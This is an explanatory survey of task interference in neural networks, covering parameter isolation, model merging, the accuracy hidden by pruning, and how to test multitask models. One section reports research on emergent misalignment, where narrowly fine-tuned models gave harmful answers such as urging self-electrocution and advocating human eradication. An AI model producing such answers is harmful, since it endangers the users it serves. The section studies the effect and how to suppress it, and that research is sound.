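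A small linear example shows why interference can be greatest when the tasks' inputs partly overlap. Suppose task A's input is (1, 0), task B's is a vector of length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. The output is the dot product of the input and the weights, and it should be 1 for both tasks. After learning A, the weights are (1, 0), so B's output is c. Training on B raises that output by 1 − c, which changes A's output by c(1 − c). This change is zero when the inputs are identical (c = 1) or at right angles (c = 0), and largest between these extremes, at c = 0.5. With more overlap, a given change in B's output changes A's output more, but B's output also needs to change less.

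*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) proposes a similar explanation for networks with hidden neurons. The network can learn a very similar second task by reusing an old neuron almost unchanged, and a very different one by using a spare neuron. When the second task is partly similar, the network tends to adjust the old neuron and also use a spare one, which harms performance on the first task most.

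All these results come from training tasks one after another, so they do not show that partly similar tasks interfere most when trained jointly. In the linear example, joint training removes the interference, because for any value of c, some pair of weights gives both tasks an output of 1.

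## Task regions, isolation and merging in large language models

Nobody assigns weights to tasks when training a large language model. The model might still learn to use different weights for different tasks, and developers could then find each task's region and protect it during further training. How separate the regions look depends on whether one examines single neurons and weights or patterns across many of them.

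### Shared neurons, separate directions

In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for task regions in Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B, using 15 kinds of language task. They counted a neuron as active for a task if its average output over the task's examples differed clearly from zero. They judged whether a weight was active by its average squared gradient, which is large when a small change in the weight would strongly affect the model's answers. Each task activated only a small share of the neurons and weights, but most of these were also active for other tasks. Some were active for all 15, particularly in Qwen3-4B.

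They also added eight small experts to each model and let each task use four. The tasks shared many experts, but this was unavoidable because with only eight experts, even three tasks that use four each must overlap. With 15 tasks, each expert serves 7.5 of them on average.

Tasks can activate the same neurons without interfering with one another. A neuron that helps produce grammatical English will be active in every task, but training on those tasks may not need to change it. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the shared groups correspond to basic abilities, which tasks combine in different ways, so their training method separates these abilities instead of the tasks. Across six models, it beat the strongest competing method by an average of 2.68 points on ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

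Tasks can share every neuron and still be separable. Suppose task A needs a number a, task B needs a number b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Silencing either neuron damages both tasks. But subtracting the neurons' average, a, from each neuron leaves b and −b, removing only the number task A needs.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this kind of separation with a double dissociation, a method from research on brain damage. Damaging one part of the system must harm task A and spare task B, and damaging another part must do the reverse. The first result alone would not show separation, because task A might be more fragile than task B.

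They trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. The main test used two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each network, they learned a transformation of the neurons' activity that gave each task its own block of coordinates. They then set one block to zero at every step, reversed the transformation and measured accuracy on both tasks. In the table, a higher score means more selective damage, and harm to the wrong task lowers the score. Softplus and tanh are nonlinear functions that neurons can apply.

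| What each task's block consists of | Softplus network | Tanh network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles to one another | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks are partly separable along directions that combine many neurons. The neurons themselves look completely mixed, and a search for a better way to divide them raised the score only to 0.08.

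The evidence for language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the syntax block shared its grammar and whether those in the meaning block shared its meaning, but they did not test the effect of damaging either block. In one model, the syntax score rose from 0.33 for blocks of neurons to 0.94 for directions at any angle, and the meaning score rose from 0.16 to 0.66. The model therefore stores the two kinds of information in separable form, but it might not be able to lose one and keep using the other. Syntax and meaning are also aspects of every sentence, so they are not separate tasks in the way that recognising digits and predicting house prices are.

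A task that uses its own direction in weight space is harder to protect than one that uses its own neurons. A mask over weights cannot isolate a direction that involves all of them, so training on other tasks has to use updates orthogonal to that direction, as in Gradient Projection Memory.

An experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shows that a change aimed at one task can affect another. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) multiplied the output of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5, and performance on poetry fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 did not affect arithmetic. They explain the difference by the order of the layers, since a change in layer 8 affects everything computed later. This explanation is incomplete because arithmetic results also have to pass through layer 21 to reach the output.

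### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can also locate a task by checking which weights change when the model learns it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores or preferences for answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all layers.

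They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The average test score rose from 40.3 to 41.9 in one run and from 69.8 to 72.2 in the other, and the final weights were almost identical to those from the original runs. However, these subnetworks are hard to use for isolation because finding one required training the whole model first, and all the other weights were still used when the model ran.

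Training on different datasets also tended to change the same weights. In one comparison, a run on one dataset changed 36.7% of the weights and a run on another changed 14.6%. The first set contained 67.1% of the second, compared with about 36.7% if the two sets were unrelated. This overlap makes it less likely that different tasks will naturally settle in different weights.

Rounding accounts for part of these results. The models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. A change of 0.0001 to such a weight usually disappears. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the gradients in reinforcement learning are dense, but the usual small learning rates keep most changes below the rounding threshold. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that far fewer weights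 appear unchanged in a 32-bit format.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises Mukherjee and colleagues for treating any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on their size. Its own test still found that reinforcement learning left far more of the weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%).

Rounding might also explain some of the overlap between runs. The number format represents small weights more finely, so a small change to them is more likely to survive rounding. Two runs could then appear to change the same small weights, regardless of their tasks.

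The number of changed weights also depends on how familiar the training data are. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had produced itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar data left only 6.8% unchanged. The count may therefore reflect how far training had to move the model more than where the model stores a task.

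### Freezing the most important weights

Two methods from 2026 try to protect task regions during supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DPI*, propose Dynamic Parameter Isolation, which has three steps:

1. Briefly train a separate copy of the model on each task, and mark the 1% of weights that change most as the task's core.
2. Put tasks whose cores overlap into the same group.
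3. Train the groups one after another, with joint training inside each group, and freeze the cores of all earlier groups.

To measure overlap, the method divides the number of weights in both cores by the number in at least one. If two cores of 100 weights share 20, the result is 20/180, or 0.11. This is just above the threshold of 0.1 used in the experiments, so the two tasks train together. Two random cores, each holding 1% of the weights, would score about 0.005. If task A overlaps enough with B, and B with C, all three train together even if A and C share no core weights.

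Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, argue that a fixed core goes out of date as training proceeds. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation, keeps a running importance score S for each weight and updates it at every step from the gradient g:

S ← 0.99·S + 0.01·g²

It rescales the scores within each layer, because some layers have much larger gradients than others. Every 500 steps, it freezes the 1% of weights with the highest scores and releases the rest.

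With both methods, models learned mathematical word problems (GSM8K), logic puzzles, programming and two kinds of instruction following. The table gives accuracy on the word problems for one model from each paper.

| Training method | LLaMA-2-7B, Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B, Lin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint fine-tuning | 48.2% | 55.6% |
| Stages with random groups of tasks | 49.5% | 56.9% |
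| Stages with tasks grouped by subject | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| Dynamic Parameter Isolation | 53.4% | – |
| Fixed mask | – | 59.2% |
| Evolving Parameter Isolation | – | 61.8% |

Isolation also gave the best results on the other four datasets and on all the other models in both papers. Freezing about 1% of the weights worked best. Freezing 5% or 10% lowered Dynamic Parameter Isolation's scores, probably because it left fewer weights to train on later tasks.

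Lin and colleagues used the same overlap measure to track how much the set of important weights drifts. The overlap with the first mask was 78.3% after a quarter of training and 44.7% at the end. Two masks of equal size with an overlap of 44.7% share 62% of their weights, so 38% of the original weights had been replaced. They misread the measure when they conclude that more than half had been replaced.

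It is also unclear what the drift means. Gradients more than 500 steps old account for less than 1% of the weighting in the importance score. When a new task begins, the next mask should therefore protect mainly the weights that the new task would change most, and it may release those that old tasks need. Lin and colleagues do observe that the mask reorganises right after a change of task. Measuring importance on the old tasks' data would show whether those tasks had come to depend on different weights.

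Moving the mask explains only about half of Evolving Parameter Isolation's improvement over a fixed mask. On LLaMA-3-8B, the combined score for all five datasets was 7.68 with a fixed mask and 7.98 with Evolving Parameter Isolation. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the fixed mask's combined score to 7.82.

These results need independent confirmation. The two papers have two authors in common, and the base models date from 2023 and 2024. Neither paper's main comparison includes networks trained on one task each, so these comparisons don't show how much interference remains. The reported experiments also don't include a mask of randomly chosen weights, which would have shown whether the choice of weights matters. The results are also unusually regular. Training in random stages raised accuracy on the word problems by 1.2 or 1.3 points on each of the eight models, although one would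 expect the gains to vary more across different models and random groups.

### Why frozen weights do not protect the whole task

Unlike PackNet, these two methods do not guarantee that an old task's outputs stay the same. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 weights. Training on task A raises one weight by 0.5 and each of the other 99 by 0.01, which adds 1.49 in total. A core of 1% contains only the first weight. If a later task reverses the 99 small changes, the output loses 0.99 of the 1.49, even though A's core has not changed.

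PackNet protects task A by pruning the 99 small changes before freezing the rest, and by switching off later tasks' weights when it runs A. Dynamic Parameter Isolation does neither, so later training can alter A through 99% of the weights, but the model needs no stored masks or task labels when it runs.

Evolving Parameter Isolation offers even less protection, since it can later unfreeze a weight. Under Dynamic Parameter Isolation, tasks in the same group still train jointly, so their gradients can conflict.

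### Adding fine-tuned models together

Model merging combines models after training. Developers fine-tune several copies of one model separately, then add up the changes. If θ₀ is the original model and θₜ the version tuned for task t, the task vector is τₜ = θₜ − θ₀, and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + α · Σ τₜ

where α is a scaling factor. This is task arithmetic, the simplest form of merging. It requires no further training, and the merged model is no larger than the original.

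Merging models can lose accuracy even when the tasks don't overwrite one another's changes. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, gave each of eight image tasks its own random eighth of the weights to train, so no two tasks changed the same weight. The separate models averaged 89.8% accuracy, and the merged model kept 76.6% of their accuracy. With ordinary fine-tuning, where tasks could change the same weights, the merged model kept 77.0%.

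Removing all overlap therefore did not reduce the loss. The changes made for each task were intact, but the merged model also applied the changes for the other seven tasks whenever it ran. The toy network had the same problem on a small scale, since each task trained its own weight but ran on both. Running each task with only its own changes would restore the accuracy of its separate model.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that masks also work after ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, TALL-masks, keeps a merged change for task t if

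|τₜ| ≥ λ · |Σ τ − τₜ|

where Σ τ is the sum of all the tasks' changes to that weight and λ is a number chosen for each task. The rule asks whether task t's own change is large compared with everything the other tasks added. Suppose tasks A, B and C change a weight by 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is 1. The sum is 0.5. A keeps this change, since the others contributed nothing in total. B's change of −0.1 is much smaller than the remaining 0.6, so B switches the merged change off and uses the original weight. C does the same.

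The table shows average accuracy on image tasks for CLIP ViT-B/32, a small image model.

| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 48.4% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.4% | 60.6% |
| TIES-Merging | 75.1% | 68.0% | 63.4% |
| Consensus Merging | 75.0% | 70.4% | 65.4% |
| Task arithmetic with TALL-masks | 92.6% | 90.1% | 90.6% |
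| Separate models | 92.8% | 90.9% | 91.3% |

With 20 tasks, task arithmetic scored only 4.5 points higher than no fine-tuning. *BYOM* (2023) found that four merging methods also declined rapidly as the number of tasks grew, and that even similar tasks interfere. Larger models seem to lose less accuracy. With 20 tasks, task arithmetic kept 78.0% of the separate models' accuracy on ViT-L/14, compared with 66.8% on ViT-B/32.

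Masks nearly eliminated the loss, so the information about each task is still present after merging. They needed only about a seventh of the storage of 20 separate models. But the method needs the separately tuned models to build the masks, and the task identity to choose among them. How the masks are chosen also matters. Simpler masks, which kept 10% of the weights for each task and selected them by size alone, reached only 75.3% with 20 tasks.

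TIES-Merging and Consensus Merging each produce a single model that runs without masks. *TIES-Merging* (2023) addresses weights that training on one task raises and training on another lowers. It removes small changes, chooses one sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. Consensus Merging, also from Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, uses the TALL-masks to find and remove merged changes that matter to at most one task. Removing a change that only one task needs can raise average performance across tasks because the change no longer interferes with the others.

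### Measuring overlap by direction

The experiment with separate eighths shows that counting the weights that more than one task changes can miss interference. Recent methods therefore compare the input and output directions of each task's weight changes. A singular value decomposition finds these directions by splitting the change to a layer's weight matrix into pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction v and adds to the layer's output along one direction u, with a strength σ called the singular value.

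Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses these pieces to define Singular Task Interference:

I = ‖(UᵀU − 1) Σ (VᵀV − 1)‖₁

The columns of U and V are the output and input directions of all the tasks, Σ is the diagonal matrix of their strengths, 1 is the identity matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all entries. If two tasks have one piece each, this reduces to

I = |c · d| · (σ₁ + σ₂)

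where c is the cosine of the angle between their output directions and d is the cosine between their input directions. With both strengths equal to 1, interference is 2 if the directions are identical, 0.5 if both cosines are 0.5, and 0 if either pair is at right angles.

The score can be zero because the two tasks' input directions are at right angles, or because only their output directions are. In the first case, an input along one task's direction does not trigger the other task's change. In the second, it still does, but the change affects a different part of the layer's output. Later layers might still respond to that change, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee that merging will do no harm.

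Crisostomi's merging method keeps each task's strongest directions and makes the directions of different tasks closer to perpendicular. Lower interference went together with higher accuracy for sets of 8, 14 and 20 tasks. Measuring accuracy directly is still more reliable than inferring it from interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, which is to compare accuracy on one task before and after merging in another.

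The directions of weight changes do not always show how well models will merge. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the changes from two reinforcement learning runs were almost at right angles in every layer, which should make them easy to merge. Yet with every standard merging method tried, the merged model was worse at mathematical word problems than the original models were on average. Merging improved models tuned on example answers, but those models started with lower accuracy and so had more room to improve. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reinforcement learning run finds its own fragile shortcut, which the other run's changes disrupt.

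This finding is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues observed, because two runs can change the same weights in directions that are at right angles. For example, one run could change two weights by (1, 1) and the other could change them by (1, −1).

In another case, weight changes at nearly right angles did combine with almost no loss of accuracy. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) took seven image models with the same design but different pretraining. For each of eight tasks, they trained a small set of changes for every model, added the seven sets together and applied the sum to each model. Accuracy averaged 90.06%, compared with 90.34% when each model used only its own changes and 59.85% with none. When they left a model's own changes out of the sum, its accuracy averaged 59.91%, so the other six sets had almost no effect.

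Here each model responds mainly to the changes trained for it, so the model selects among them as a mask would. Merging different tasks into one model provides no such selector. Watanabe and colleagues also point out that the right angles cannot be the full explanation, since a single set of changes trained jointly for all seven models reached 89.34%.

### Current merging results

Newer methods have narrowed the gap between merged and separate models. In *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, Wang, Zou and Li (2026) express all tasks' weight changes in one set of directions and measure how strongly each task uses each direction. They merge the directions that the tasks use about equally, and separately add those that one or a few tasks dominate, with their own scaling factor. In one layer of a Llama model, the 10% of directions used most unevenly accounted for 53% of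 the total size of the changes, so a merging method cannot treat them as noise.

The table compares TIES-Merging with and without this preparation. Scores are percentages of the separate models' performance. The image and text models each combine eight tasks, and the Llama and Gemma models combine programming, mathematics and multilingual skills.

| Model | TIES-Merging | With common and unique directions separated |
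| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 (images) | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 88.5 | 94.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large (text classification) | 47.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Gemma, 9 billion weights | 91.1 | 95.3 |

The preparation improved 42 of the 44 combinations of 11 models and four merging methods. It also improved Consensus Merging on every model. This is somewhat surprising, because Consensus Merging benefits from deleting changes that only one task uses, while Wang, Zou and Li's method benefits from keeping directions that one task dominates. The two are not direct opposites, though, because a direction combines many weights.

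Model size doesn't fully explain the differences in the table. The smaller Llama model kept only about 70% of the separate models' performance, while the even smaller Gemma model kept 97%. Another repair method, from *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026), reduced the average performance gap between merged and separate models from 12.13 to 5.77 points across 21 combinations of models and merging methods.

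The best scores come from preparing the models for merging with extra training. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) does this for five models specialised in following instructions, programming, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. The merged models averaged 102.9% of the specialists' scores with Llama and 104.6% with Gemma. An average above 100% can still include losses on some skills, since a model that reached 140% on one skill and 95% on each of the other four would average 104%. These language-model results also involve only three to five skills, far fewer than the 20 tasks on which merged image models lost the most.

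## What interference means for the reliability of multitask models

An average score across tasks is of little use to someone who relies on only one of them. Separate subnetworks are more useful to that person because they can guarantee that adding other tasks will not change the results. This guarantee holds only under certain conditions and covers less than readers may expect.

### What isolation guarantees

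Let m be task A's mask, θ the weights and s everything else that A's computation uses, such as biases, normalisation values, the output layer and input preprocessing. The network's output for an input x is then f(x; m⊙θ, s). If later training leaves m⊙θ and s unchanged, the output stays the same for every x, including untested inputs. A's old test results remain valid, so only the new task needs testing.

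Isolation saves a lot of testing as tasks accumulate. Adding 20 tasks one at a time takes 20 tests if the tasks are isolated. If each addition could affect every earlier task, the earlier tasks would need retesting each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tests.

Interference can return through three channels:

- **Wrong task identity.** The system applies another task's mask to an old task's input. If it has to infer the task, each added task can make this more likely.
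- **Retrained shared layers or normalisation.** Some designs leave parts in common, as RSN2 did with the convolutional layers for its three face tasks. Normalisation averages can also move without any gradient.
- **Shared input processing.** Suppose a program subtracts the average brightness of all training images from each pixel. If that average is 100, a pixel of 120 enters the network as 20. If a new task's darker images bring the average down to 70, the same pixel enters as 50, and every old task receives inputs it never trained on.

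A developer can easily check all three conditions by saving the whole system's outputs on a fixed set of old inputs and comparing them with the new outputs after each change. The inputs don't need known correct answers, and any difference beyond rounding error means that one of the conditions has failed.

The guarantee does not make A's outputs correct, however. Freezing a subnetwork preserves its mistakes too, including any that its average accuracy hides.

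### What pruned networks forget

Pruning can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while changing the results for particular inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times at each of several pruning rates. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the overall average. They also counted the test images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'.

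| Weights pruned | Average accuracy | Classes that departed from the average change | Images with a different usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At a pruning rate of 70%, average accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but for more than a third of the classes, the change in accuracy differed from the average change. Some classes did better than the average change and some did worse, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

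The smaller counts mean little. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass by chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which hardly affected accuracy, changed the usual answer for 2,019 images, so roughly that many changes may be due to ordinary variation between sets of networks. The counts at 70% and 90% are well above both figures.

The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. In a study with 85 people, 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, against 9% of the others, so some of the changed answers were not really errors. But 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, against 9% of the others, and losing that ability makes a network less useful.

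RSN2's subnetworks have pruning rates of 75% to 90%, so they may match a baseline's average accuracy but still do worse on some inputs. This risk is probably smaller for easy tasks. On CIFAR-10, Hooker and colleagues found that at 90% pruning, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average for only two of the ten classes.

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, ran the same kind of test on text, with eight pruning methods and two older language models. The texts whose usual answer changed were longer and harder to read than the rest, and they came from both common and rare classes. Accuracy fell much more on these texts than on average, partly because the comparison selects texts whose answers changed.

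### Recent evidence from language models

Light pruning can badly damage a large language model's performance on one task. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports that, in three model families, removing about 1% of the channels in the fully connected layers lowered scores on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 17.8 to 64.5 points. The effects on two other question-answering tests varied with the model and the hardware.

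The same pruning can also reduce accuracy much more in one language than in another. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B without retraining it. When the model had to answer questions in its own words, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

Multiple-choice tests would have missed much of this damage. Of the Swahili questions that the original model answered correctly both with and without a list of choices, the pruned model could answer 39% only with the list. The knowledge was often still there, because when Wen and colleagues drew ten answers per question, the correct one appeared for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. Methods such as PackNet retrain after pruning, which may repair many failures of this kind.

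Compression can do more damage to common cases than to rare ones. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models under 11 compression methods, which either prune weights or store them with fewer bits. Mild compression preserved well-known and obscure facts at similar rates. Stronger compression tended to remove a larger proportion of the well-known facts, although the models still answered questions about them more accurately than about obscure ones. The models often remained confident in answers that compression had made wrong, so a drop in confidence is not a reliable warning.

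An average does not always hide the harm. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found hidden harm to some groups of speakers in one collection of speech recordings, but not consistently in another. In the second collection, pruning more layers widened the gap between speakers with South Asian and US accents, but the overall error rate also rose from the first step, so anyone monitoring that rate would have noticed a problem.

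### Why one change means retesting every task

No task has the isolation guarantee in a fully shared model. Suppose an update improves nine tasks by 1.2 points each and makes a tenth 6 points worse. The mean change is

(9 × 1.2 − 6) / 10 = +0.48 points

so a report that gives only the mean describes an improvement. The average loss of Dag and colleagues' multilingual models hid harm to individual languages in the same way.

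Whether an update for one task will harm another depends on how the two tasks' gradients align, so it can't be predicted from the updated task alone. Even gradient conflicts don't reliably predict how the finished model will perform, so the only way to find out is to test it on every task.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025), a fully fine-tuned Llama3-8B averaged 0.816 on eight target datasets, but its accuracy on general tests fell from 0.61 to about 0.15. A method that kept only some of the weight changes averaged 0.814 on the target datasets and left general accuracy at 0.61. Testing only on the target datasets would have missed this difference in general accuracy.

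A model's score on a task can stay the same while the questions it answers correctly change, which harms users who depend on the ones it now gets wrong. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models answered different questions correctly.

### Narrow training, broad changes

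Retesting every known task may still not be enough, because training can change behaviour nobody had listed as a task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication.

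A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues trained on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so flawed code alone does not explain it.

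Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on 168 unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

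One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character, and training on bad examples strengthens a harmful one. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate directions, and found one associated with a "toxic persona". Adding this direction to the original model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed the misalignment.

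Nadaf identified a similar group of directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Removing them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning in general. Removing the directions from the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), which is discouraging for methods that try to prevent interference by restricting updates.

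Other work attributes the breadth of the misalignment to training itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one task. If so, the effect would resemble interference between tasks that share directions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activity in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated ones.

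The effect is also less stable than the early results suggest. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original contrast. Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments largely to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

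A single misalignment rate can hide differences between behaviours, just as a mean over tasks can hide differences between tasks. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models after training on each of 13 datasets, and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

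A system could limit the damage by keeping the fine-tuned weights separate and using them only for programming requests. Other questions would run on the original weights and get the same answers as before. But any question the system mistook for a programming request would still go to the fine-tuned model.

### Interference without any training

Tasks can also interfere when a model performs them together, even though its weights do not change. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items, such as repeated letter a's separated by commas. They defined counting capacity as the length up to which a model usually counts exactly.

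They then placed a second task before the row and asked for both answers. The second task was to follow a chain of links between words, apply a rule to a row of digits, or apply a rule to a grid of digits. Two controls added a similar amount of text but little work. One was a grid with its answer printed in the prompt, and the other was a passage with a simple reading question. They measured capacity five times per condition in each of two models, for a total of 60 measurements.

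| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash, mean capacity | Share of capacity alone | Claude Sonnet 5, mean capacity | Share of capacity alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 357 | 100% | 95 | 100% |
| Control: grid with answer given | 324 | 91% | 88 | 93% |
| Control: reading question | 367 | 103% | 85 | 90% |
| Chain of links | 332 | 93% | 63 | 67% |
| Rule on a row | 387 | 108% | 87 | 92% |
| Rule on a grid | 291 | 81% | 84 | 89% |

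The chain had its clearest effect on Claude Sonnet 5. The model's capacity was between 62 and 64 in all five measurements, compared with 91 to 100 for counting alone, although it always followed the chain correctly. The grid rule lowered Gemini's capacity by 19%, but that result did not differ significantly from the control with the answer given (p = 0.24).

Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of its counting capacity under the grid rule but solved only 65% of the grids, even though they were well within the size it could handle alone. The interference may therefore have affected the grids instead of the count, and checking only the count would miss this.

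In single measurements, the row rule seemed to reduce capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude, but neither effect held up over five measurements. Dai and Fan conclude that the evidence for a shared capacity is limited to one second task in each model. Sending the two tasks as separate requests should avoid such interference where it occurs, and a system that runs one mask at a time already works this way.

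### Measurements that would support a reliability claim

To show that a multitask model is as reliable as separate models, researchers need to report the change from a single-task baseline for every task and set a tolerance for that change in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a tolerance.

The tolerance determines how many test questions are necessary. If a share p of the questions changes between right and wrong, and the two models are in fact equally accurate, a standard test has an 80% chance of confirming that they differ by less than a margin d with about

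n = 6.18 · p / d²

questions. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 17.66% of the results had changed. Confirming equivalence within 2 points would have taken about 2,730 problems.

Reports should give the worst task's result alongside the mean, but the worst of many results will look bad partly by chance. If performance on 20 tasks has not really changed and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest result will show an average loss of about 1.9 points. Training with several random seeds and reporting the spread helps to tell a real loss from bad luck. The seed can also change which method looks better. When Singh varied only the random sample of text used to guide compression, the ranking of two methods reversed in 5 of 8 comparisons.

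Rare cases need their own test set. With 50 test images in a class and 80% accuracy, the standard error of that accuracy is nearly 6 points, so an ordinary test can miss a substantial drop in accuracy. Even if a model makes no errors on 300 rare cases, we can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its error rate on such cases is below about 1%.

If a system has to infer which task an input belongs to, its tests must include that step, because giving it the correct task hides any mistakes it would make in choosing. Evaluators should report how often the system chooses wrongly for each task. With ten equally common tasks, an overall rate of 2% could mean that the system chooses wrongly for 20% of one task's inputs and none of the others'.
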